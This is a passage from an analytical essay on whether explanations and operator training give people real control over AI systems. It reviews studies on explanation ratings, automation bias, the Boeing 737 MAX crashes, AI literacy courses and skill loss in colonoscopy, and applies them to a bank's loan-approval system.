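Most evaluations of explanations measure users' opinions of them. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues developed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) to measure how well users feel they understand the system. They distinguish satisfaction from the *goodness* of an explanation, which independent judges assess with a checklist. In the version of the scale in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), users rate eight statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", including that the explanations "are satisfactory to me" and that they "allow me to judge when I should and should not trust it".

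*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2019) introduced the System Causability Scale as a quick way to judge whether an explanation or explanatory interface suits its purpose. Its ten statements include "I could change the level of detail on demand" and "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations". *APOLLO* (2024), a study of a tool that warns people about phishing emails, adds up the ten ratings and divides by 50. Since the lowest rating is 1, the score runs from 0.2 to 1, and 0.6 is only the midpoint. The scale's creators also caution that the steps between ratings may not be equal, which makes averages questionable.

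The evidence that these scales measure quality is weak. Hoffman and colleagues had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The bad ones were also easy to spot because they were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. A harder test would use explanations that are fluent and accurate but don't help the user.

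Ratings on some statements can also be misleading. Research summarised in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people notice whether a language model's responses are consistent more than whether they are correct. A system that made the same mistake every time could therefore get a good rating on the statement about inconsistencies. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants who intervened in the model's reasoning gave lower ratings on several statements, including that one, possibly because they had looked at the explanations more closely.

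*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* suggests a more modest use for ratings. Domain experts completed an adapted causability scale after each round of work with an AI agent, and researchers used the answers to ask detailed follow-up questions about how well the explanations supported the experts' control. A loan officer's low rating, for example, is much more useful when someone also asks what was missing from the explanation.

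### Explanations that people like

Psychologists call an explanation *placebic* if it looks like a reason but adds no information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared such explanations with useful ones. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for fictional Americans to claim their Social Security pension. During practice, everyone saw the right answer after each choice. One group got no explanation, a second got placebic explanations, such as that filing at 70 pays the most in the long run, and a third got useful ones, such as that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then took a test without help.

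People who had received useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. The useful explanations clearly beat the placebic ones ($p = 0.0025$), yet the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) had used the same design with chess puzzles, comparing "This move is the most advantageous" with a message that named the tactic. Useful explanations again improved test performance, but satisfaction did not differ between useful and placebic explanations.

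In the pension study, people who did better on the test gave higher ratings to statements about whether the practice had prepared them ($r = -0.39$ between rating and error), whereas enjoyment of the AI had almost no relation to performance. Participants had seen their test errors before they filled in the questionnaire, so they may just have been reporting their results. The difference therefore doesn't show that asking users what they can do is more informative than asking what they like.

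Unlike the people in the pension study, who were taught to decide alone, most loan officers see the system's recommendation when they decide. An explanation can then do harm by making a wrong recommendation more convincing. Two works from 2021 shaped this debate. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) summarise Bansal and colleagues as finding that explanations made people accept more incorrect recommendations without improving the joint performance of person and AI. They cite Buçinca and colleagues for the mechanism, overreliance, which is closely related to automation bias.

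Explanations from language models seem to have the same effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

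Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups ($p = 0.44$). People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than with none ($p = 0.03$), and exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations mostly slowed people down. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which should have made misleading explanations easier to spot, but loan officers often get that feedback only months later, if at all.

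An explanation can also raise confidence without improving the decision. In the first of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their own answer after each. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

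Explanations don't always make people more confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about equally confident whether the AI explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or explained nothing, with averages between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7. They were more confident when the AI's certainty was high. Lukassen and colleagues used language models as stand-ins for human readers and found that explanations of energy forecasts raised confidence but not accuracy, and made the models less likely to flag unreliable forecasts. This result is better evidence about automated reviewers than about human ones.

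### When explanations help

The strongest recent result in favour of explanations comes from the third experiment by Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 was right on exactly six out of ten.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers | Overall accuracy | Rated understanding (1–5) |
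|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | Not asked |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 3.26 |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.85 |
| Explanation written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.40 |

People who read the AI's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, as a good explanation should help people do. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one was probably copied by mistake, but the gain in accuracy is large.

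The likely reason is that readers could check the explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an argument with the text and find any that don't follow. With a prediction about a student's grades, the reader can check the explanation only against a general sense of what affects grades. If this is right, an explanation that points to a line on a payslip should help a loan officer more than one that describes the applicant as "high risk". But Cohen and colleagues changed the model as well as the task. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the explanations for the visual puzzles, so better explanations might account for some of the difference.

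Showing people probabilities has had mixed results. Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 work, in which people made better decisions with information about uncertainty than with a prediction alone. In the second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which gave visual puzzles to 100 people, those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, while those who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2%. The difference between the displays was not quite significant ($p = 0.055$). On the LSAT questions, people who saw probabilities corrected somewhat more of the AI's errors than people who saw only its answer, but they also accepted fewer of its right answers, so their overall accuracy was no better.

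In the same two experiments, people who read language-model explanations rated their understanding similarly, at 4.10 for the visual puzzles and 4.40 for the LSAT, but they corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors in one case and 47.5% in the other. An assessor who saw only the ratings would think the explanations about equally good. Ratings of perceived quality can show whether users find a display clear and are willing to use it, but not whether the information is true, whether the stated confidence is calibrated, or whether people catch more errors.

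Low ratings are therefore more informative than high ones. If officers can't follow a screen, the bank has a reason to fix it whatever the other tests show. When they rate it highly, the bank can turn the statements they agreed with into questions that have right answers. For example, officers who agree that the explanations show how accurate the system is should be able to estimate its accuracy on overtime cases, and the bank can compare their estimates with the real figure.

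## Why is operator training counted as part of human control?

There are practical, moral and institutional arguments for counting operator training as part of human control, although it looks out of place beside the other two criteria. An override and a screen are parts of the system, and an assessor can inspect them without meeting the loan officer, but training changes the officer. A bank might therefore treat training as a personnel matter and say that its officers have control as soon as the override works.

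### Automation takes away practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, makes the practical argument. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks nobody knew how to automate, which may include taking over when something goes wrong, but they lose the routine work that kept them in practice.

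Experienced plant operators can move a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may become a beginner again. That person then has to take over when the process is already going wrong and controlling it takes better than average skill.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge expected that without practical exercises, people would understand little of what they learned in a classroom and remember even less. Automated plants at the time also relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have the same experience.

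A loan officer has no manual skill to lose, but the rest of the argument applies. Someone who assessed applications unaided for ten years can probably tell when a refusal looks odd. After three years of reviewing an AI system's recommendations, the same officer may be worse at this. A colleague who joined last year has never assessed an application alone, but both still have the right to override the system.

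Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because operators get almost no practice at handling failures when a system fails only once a year. A bank, however, would be more inclined to cut its training budget as its system improved.

Bainbridge relied on other people's studies rather than a new experiment, but Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, credits the argument with predicting problems that later led to accidents. Bainbridge also identified limits to what training can do. Even a highly motivated person can't watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour, and some failures unfold too fast for anyone to react. Bainbridge thought engineers shouldn't build a plant if they can't automate the response to such failures and the consequences would be unacceptable. The case for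 training therefore covers only interventions that a well-practised person could make in time.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful human control* is enough control that the outcome depends on human reasons and a person can fairly be held responsible for it. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where people used it for years without agreeing on what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions, adapted from philosophical work on free will and responsibility.

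*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the system would have done if those reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves and huskies but was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

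A bank's reason for refusing a loan is that the applicant is unlikely to repay it. Suppose an AI system refuses a nurse because it reads overtime pay as zero. It would have refused the nurse even if the overtime pay had been twice as high, so the refusal doesn't track the bank's reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count operators as part of the decision-making system, so a loan officer who spots the error and overrides the refusal can make the decision track the bank's reason again.

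The reasons can come from someone other than the operator. A self-driving car should follow traffic law even if its driver interprets the law differently. The reasons can also be bad ones. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is therefore culpable.

*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like the drunk driver, who can't control the car at the time of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

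An untrained loan officer can fail both requirements. An officer who has never heard of the overtime problem can't foresee wrongful refusals. The officer may also feel that the system makes the decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven link this weak sense of ownership to too little training and experience.

But tracing requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain. An engineer at the provider could satisfy it even if no loan officer understood the system, so the condition alone doesn't show that operators need training. It becomes relevant to operators because of how organisations divide up work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but, lacking training, overestimates the weapon. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility,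 which leaves a *responsibility gap*.

I think it follows that whoever the organisation intends to hold responsible has to understand the system. At the bank, that is usually the loan officer. This requirement is narrower than training everyone, and harder to avoid.

### Control on paper

The institutional argument starts from what an organisation claims when it lists human control as a safeguard. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that human choices have to shape the final outcome, so the right to operate the system is not enough for human control.

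A bank's policy might state that officers can override any recommendation from an AI system. That would be true even of an officer who lacks the skill to tell when a recommendation is suspect, or one who needs a supervisor's signature every time they reject one. In either case, the bank may still wrongly refuse an applicant.

A bank can use training to build officers' skill and tell them what they may do with it, which is presumably why the EU's AI Act requires competence, training and authority together. If a bank has done neither, appointing an officer adds little control.

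### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, show what can happen when a safety assessment relies on people nobody has prepared. The software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but the case is still relevant because the pilots had a working override.

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators, describes how it worked as first delivered:

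1. MCAS became active when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and either of two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.
2. It moved the stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels.
4. If they did so and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

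A separate pair of cutout switches disconnected the electric motor that MCAS used, after which the pilots had to adjust the stabilizer by hand.

Indonesian investigators found that neither the flight manual nor the crew training included information about MCAS, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS and had a design objective of "Level B" training, which pilots can complete without a simulator. According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, the motive was commercial, because less simulator training made the aircraft cheaper for airlines to operate.

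On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Then the nose began to drop. Over six minutes, MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they countered only partly. The crash killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a similar sensor fault preceded the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157.

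Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, and had relied on pilots to deal with it. The NTSB lists Boeing's assumptions, which were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement | It came with a shaking control column and several alerts, none of which named MCAS |
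| Pilots would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls | The Lion Air crew did so repeatedly, and MCAS kept starting again |
| Trained pilots would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer | Neither accident crew carried it out at the first automatic movement |

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the pilots saw none of the other alerts that the fault would cause. Boeing assumed that a pilot would react in about four seconds, but the television station KTVQ reports that internal Boeing data from 2012 showed one of the company's test pilots taking more than ten seconds in a simulator.

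Telling pilots afterwards did not solve the problem. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to describe the effects of a faulty sensor and instruct pilots to leave the cutout switches off. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed those switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. By then the aircraft was badly out of balance, and they had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. About half a minute before impact, the electric motor seems to have been back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

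None of this proves that better training would have prevented the crashes. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault, worked out that the cutout switches stopped it, and landed safely. The Indonesian investigators also found weaknesses in how the accident crew flew manually, ran checklists and communicated. The Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, reproduces their finding that these weaknesses had already appeared in training, so taking a course doesn't guarantee skill. The NTSB stresses that it didn't analyse the pilots' actions in its own report.

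The case is stronger evidence against counting a person as a safeguard when nobody has observed the expected response in realistic conditions. It also looks a lot like a failure of tracing. The pilots were responsible for the flight but did not know about MCAS, while Boeing's engineers knew about it and relied on the pilots. The House committee's staff conclude that the chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

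### Does training shift the blame?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. This reverses the role of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, a front-page headline blamed human error. The operators had known something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

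Certification can have the same effect. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, as it did on Air France flight 447 in 2009, the pilot is the only component that can have malfunctioned.

The argument extends easily to training records, though Elish doesn't discuss them. If a loan officer approves a disastrous batch of refusals, the bank can produce a certificate showing that the officer completed a module on the system's limits, and treat the matter as the officer's own negligence. On this view, the training criterion gives deployers an easy way to shift blame onto their staff.

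I find this objection convincing against certificates but much less so against training. Elish's complaint is that people bear responsibility for things they can't control. Training that lets an officer catch more errors reduces that problem, while a half-hour module with no practice makes it worse, because it adds responsibility without adding ability. Records can also count against the organisation. In the 737 MAX case, investigators used the absence of MCAS from the manual and the training as evidence about Boeing. If a bank knew about the overtime problem in March and its course didn't mention it in June, the course materials would show that the bank was at fault.

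The reply fails where no amount of training would have been enough. An officer with two minutes per file will miss things however good the course was, and a training certificate would then help shift the blame onto the officer, which is the problem Elish describes.

### Why not fix the design instead?

Safety engineers generally prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they add safeguards to the design, then warnings, and they rely on procedures and training last. Training ranks low because it only works if a person remembers it and acts correctly every time, often under stress. The NTSB similarly notes that experts expect aircraft design to limit the consequences of human error. If training is the weakest protection, it seems odd to make it one of three criteria for control.

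The ranking is a good reason to be suspicious of some training. If the loan system reads overtime as zero, the provider should repair it, and training officers to check every payslip for overtime is at best a stopgap. An assessor could ask why nobody has fixed each known fault in the syllabus.

But the ranking tells engineers what to try first, and some failures nearly always remain afterwards. Nobody can build a loan system that never makes a wrong recommendation, or foresee every way it will fail. Bainbridge's argument applies to these remaining failures. As better design makes them rarer, operators get less practice at handling them and need more training. After the crashes, Boeing worked on new procedures and training as well as a software update for MCAS.

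Design and training also depend on each other. The NTSB asked for clearer cockpit alerts that direct pilots to the most urgent action, because pilots can't apply the right procedure unless they know which one the situation calls for.

### What training should contain

The arguments so far imply a fairly specific syllabus rather than a general introduction to AI. It begins with the system's limits, described in a way that officers can act on. An officer who learns that the system misses overtime when a payslip runs to two pages knows which page to open, while a general warning that the system may make mistakes is useless. The checklist by Chaudhry and colleagues similarly requires a session on a tool's weaknesses.

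Officers then need practice with cases the system is known to have got wrong, mixed with plenty it got right. If every practice file contains an error, officers may simply learn to override more often. Bainbridge notes that still pictures are adequate for teaching faults visible at a glance, but faults that develop over time need a moving simulation. A screenshot can show a misread payslip, but to learn to notice a slow rise in refusals, officers would have to work through a replay of the whole week.

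Trainers can't rehearse faults that nobody has discovered, so Bainbridge proposes teaching general strategies, using rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainees don't. An officer could practise comparing today's refusals with last month's, or checking a puzzling decision against the original documents. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's paper, likewise treats variation in how people work as indispensable, although the field has tended to see it as a liability.

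Officers can practice overrides with the same drills that an evaluator would use to test them. The lesson of Boeing's simulator tests is that drills should reproduce the cause of a fault, so that trainees face every alert it would produce, including the distracting ones. Operators also have to keep practicing. Bainbridge suggests letting them take manual control for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that is impractical. At the bank, each officer could decide a few applications a week before seeing the recommendation.

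Officers also need to know that they have the authority to use their training, and where that authority ends. Confidence in overriding isn't always good. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. The bank should put in writing which decisions an officer can change alone, which need a second opinion, and whether overrides count against the officer's targets. The managers who set those targets should attend the exercise in which an officer stops a batch of letters, because they will be asking about such decisions afterward.

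## Does training make operators better at controlling AI systems?

Training sometimes helps operators catch an automated system's mistakes, but the evidence is thin and mixed. The evidence is somewhat stronger for practice with a system's failures than for general instruction about AI. The findings are hard to interpret partly because studies measure different things.

| Kind of evidence | What the bank might record about an officer | What could still be wrong |
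|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Completed the two-hour course in January | The officer may have learned nothing |
| Knowledge | Answered nine of ten questions about the system's limits | The officer may not apply the knowledge when busy |
| Behaviour on the task | Caught 14 of 20 planted errors and overrode 18 of 180 sound recommendations | The planted errors may be unlike the ones that harm applicants |
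| Outcomes | Fewer wrongful refusals reached applicants after the course | Something other than the course may explain the drop |

Most deployers probably have evidence of attendance and knowledge, because the course itself produces it. Keeping a register takes almost no effort and software can mark a quiz, whereas measuring behaviour requires planted errors and an answer key, and outcomes can take months to appear. Attendance and knowledge are also the weakest evidence, since neither requires the officer to review an application. An officer who knows that the system misreads overtime pay may still not open the payslip when there are thirty files left to review.

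Some studies don't test knowledge, but ask people how much they know. In an experiment in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), adults played the role of a language model going through its training. They then rated their own AI literacy, which is general knowledge of what AI systems can do, where they fail and what risks they carry. Their average rating was 55.22, compared with 51.44 in a control group, a difference of more than half a standard deviation. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested two short lessons on asking ChatGPT health questions with 592 Australian adults. Their main measure was whether participants intended to ask such questions, not what they went on to ask. A bank that evaluated its course in either way would learn how much its officers thought they knew or what they intended to do, but not whether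 they caught more errors.

### Practice with failures

The experiments closest to an operator's job are old and small. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Dietrich Manzey and others at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied how to reduce *complacency*, which here means checking the automation too little. They had people supervise a simulated life support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. In one experiment, 24 people learned to use the aid, and some of them saw it fail on rare occasions during training. Those people later checked its recommendations more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely.

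The other experiment, also with 24 people, used a different kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some participants experience *misses*, where the aid failed to report a fault, and told the rest only that failures might occur. Those who experienced misses became less complacent about the alarm and made fewer *omission errors* (overlooking a problem because the automation didn't report it). But they were just as complacent about the aid's diagnoses and just as likely to make *commission errors* (acting on a wrong recommendation).

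So practice seems to have taught people about the particular failure they had met. A loan officer who has practised with missing alerts might start looking for problems the system hasn't flagged, but still accept a wrong recommendation to refuse a loan when it comes with a reason. Commission errors may also be harder to train away, because some people follow a wrong recommendation without checking it, while others check it but discount what they find. Training people to check more would help only the first group.

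A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and occurs in novices and experts alike. This is consistent with the Berlin experiments if "prevented" means eliminated, but too strong if it means that training has no effect, because experiencing misses reduced omission errors, which the review counts as a result of automation bias. The review also found that "simple practice" doesn't overcome complacency. This would be expected if the automation works throughout the practice, since people then have no reason to start checking it.

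With 24 participants, neither experiment can establish how large the benefit is, and the second could easily have missed a modest effect on commission errors.

### Courses, lessons and warnings about AI

People can still be misled by wrong AI advice after a fairly long course. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

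Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies a loss of about 23 points on those cases. The loss was probably larger among physicians who read the wrong advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

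The trial shows that the course wasn't enough, but it can't show whether the course helped, because both groups had taken it. Physicians with no training might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 40. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with the same limitation, since all 60 participants had AI training.

Qazi and colleagues call the whole gap automation bias, but some of it may come from correct recommendations that only the comparison group received. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice.

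A shorter lesson did worse in a trial that included an untrained group. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year high school students to a control group or a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and its proper use. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones. The text didn't significantly reduce this, and it made students ignore more of the correct recommendations.

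The most encouraging result comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), a study in a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They also practised judging prompts and answers on topics unrelated to the later test. Two days later, they and pupils who hadn't attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts secretly left out important information.

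| Behaviour | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt that left out information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils who took the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot had answered correctly and gave modestly better final answers. Their questionnaire scores on attitudes to AI and awareness of their own thinking didn't reliably predict how they behaved, which is another reason to measure behaviour rather than rely on self-reports.

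The results have other possible explanations. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than randomizing pupils, so the classes may have differed from the start. They also had to exclude 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If weaker pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop would look more effective than it was. The difference in accepting prompts could partly reflect general caution, because the workshop's effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of prompt ($p = 0.228$). The improvement in judging answers is harder to explain that way. Clerc and colleagues did not retest the pupils later.

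Providers often rely on a warning instead of training, and there is little sign that this works. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read an argument for the other, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning on the screen and 15.3% without it. But they rarely took the advice even without the warning, so it could hardly have lowered the rate much. The result might be different for people who trust the system more.

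Changing the advice itself has had mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered questions alone and then with advice from a language model, presented in one of three ways meant to improve their reliance on it. The changes reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make people better at telling when to rely on the advice. In some contexts, people became more confident after deciding wrongly. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from a general reluctance to accept advice, which also leads people to reject good advice.

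A more recent trial had better results with an aid that rates each recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on three other language models' judgments. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians without these aids (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

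The traffic light is status information rather than training, and it partly does the checking for the physician. The trial suggests that a better display can still help people who have taken a course, so deployers shouldn't treat the course as a substitute for a better display. The light also adds a new topic for training, because physicians who rely on it may be misled when the other models make the same mistake.

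### AI literacy or practice on the particular system?

The evidence weakly favours practice on the particular system. The most direct comparison is the second Berlin experiment, in which people who had experienced a failure did better afterwards than people who had only heard that failures might happen. That experiment was small and used a simulated plant instead of a modern AI system. The evidence from language models is indirect. A text alone failed, a workshop that included practice did better, and a 20-hour course left physicians vulnerable, but these studies differed in participants, tasks and measures as well as training.

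The French workshop also suggests that general AI literacy training may work when people practise a skill they can use elsewhere. Its exercises came from other subjects, but pupils still checked prompts and answers when they worked on science problems. A course that taught loan officers to compare a decision with the original documents would be useful with any lending system, while a lecture on how neural networks learn probably wouldn't help them catch a misread payslip.

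Practice with feedback isn't guaranteed to help. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people got feedback after every decision, but explanations still didn't make them more accurate.

A third possibility is to train people in the underlying job. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

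Experience made a large difference, although even the experts got more than half of these cases wrong. The radiologists' experience wasn't randomly assigned, and a simulated product with so many errors isn't typical of clinical practice. Still, a loan officer's record of assessing loans without AI may be at least as relevant to control as a certificate in AI literacy.

### Does using AI erode operators' skill?

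If skill in the underlying job protects people from wrong advice, losing it would weaken their control. Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills they no longer practised. Researchers have recently looked for this loss in colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors' *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

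Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI system for detecting growths. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the system was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

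The study was observational and had no group of doctors who carried on without AI, so other changes over the same period could explain the drop. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

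The patients may have changed too. The second period had more men, which would normally raise the detection rate, but the patients were also slightly younger, which would lower it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, though they divided age only into under 60 and over. Examinations with AI in the second period had a detection rate of 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI in the first. That could mean AI made up for only about half of the lost skill, or that these patients had fewer adenomas to find. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). In replies to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues say they designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

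In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the drop but interpret it differently, as *skill reallocation*. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and turn to others, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. Skill reallocation would be more worrying in a loan officer who is there mainly to catch the system's errors.

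Two later studies found no loss of skill.

| Study | Doctors | When researchers measured performance without AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19, all experienced | Before AI and while it was in use on other days | Adenomas in 28.4% of examinations, then 22.4% |
| Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) | 6 experienced | Before AI and after its removal | Polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, then 27.2% |
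| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | Before AI and after its removal | Polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9%, then 36.3% |
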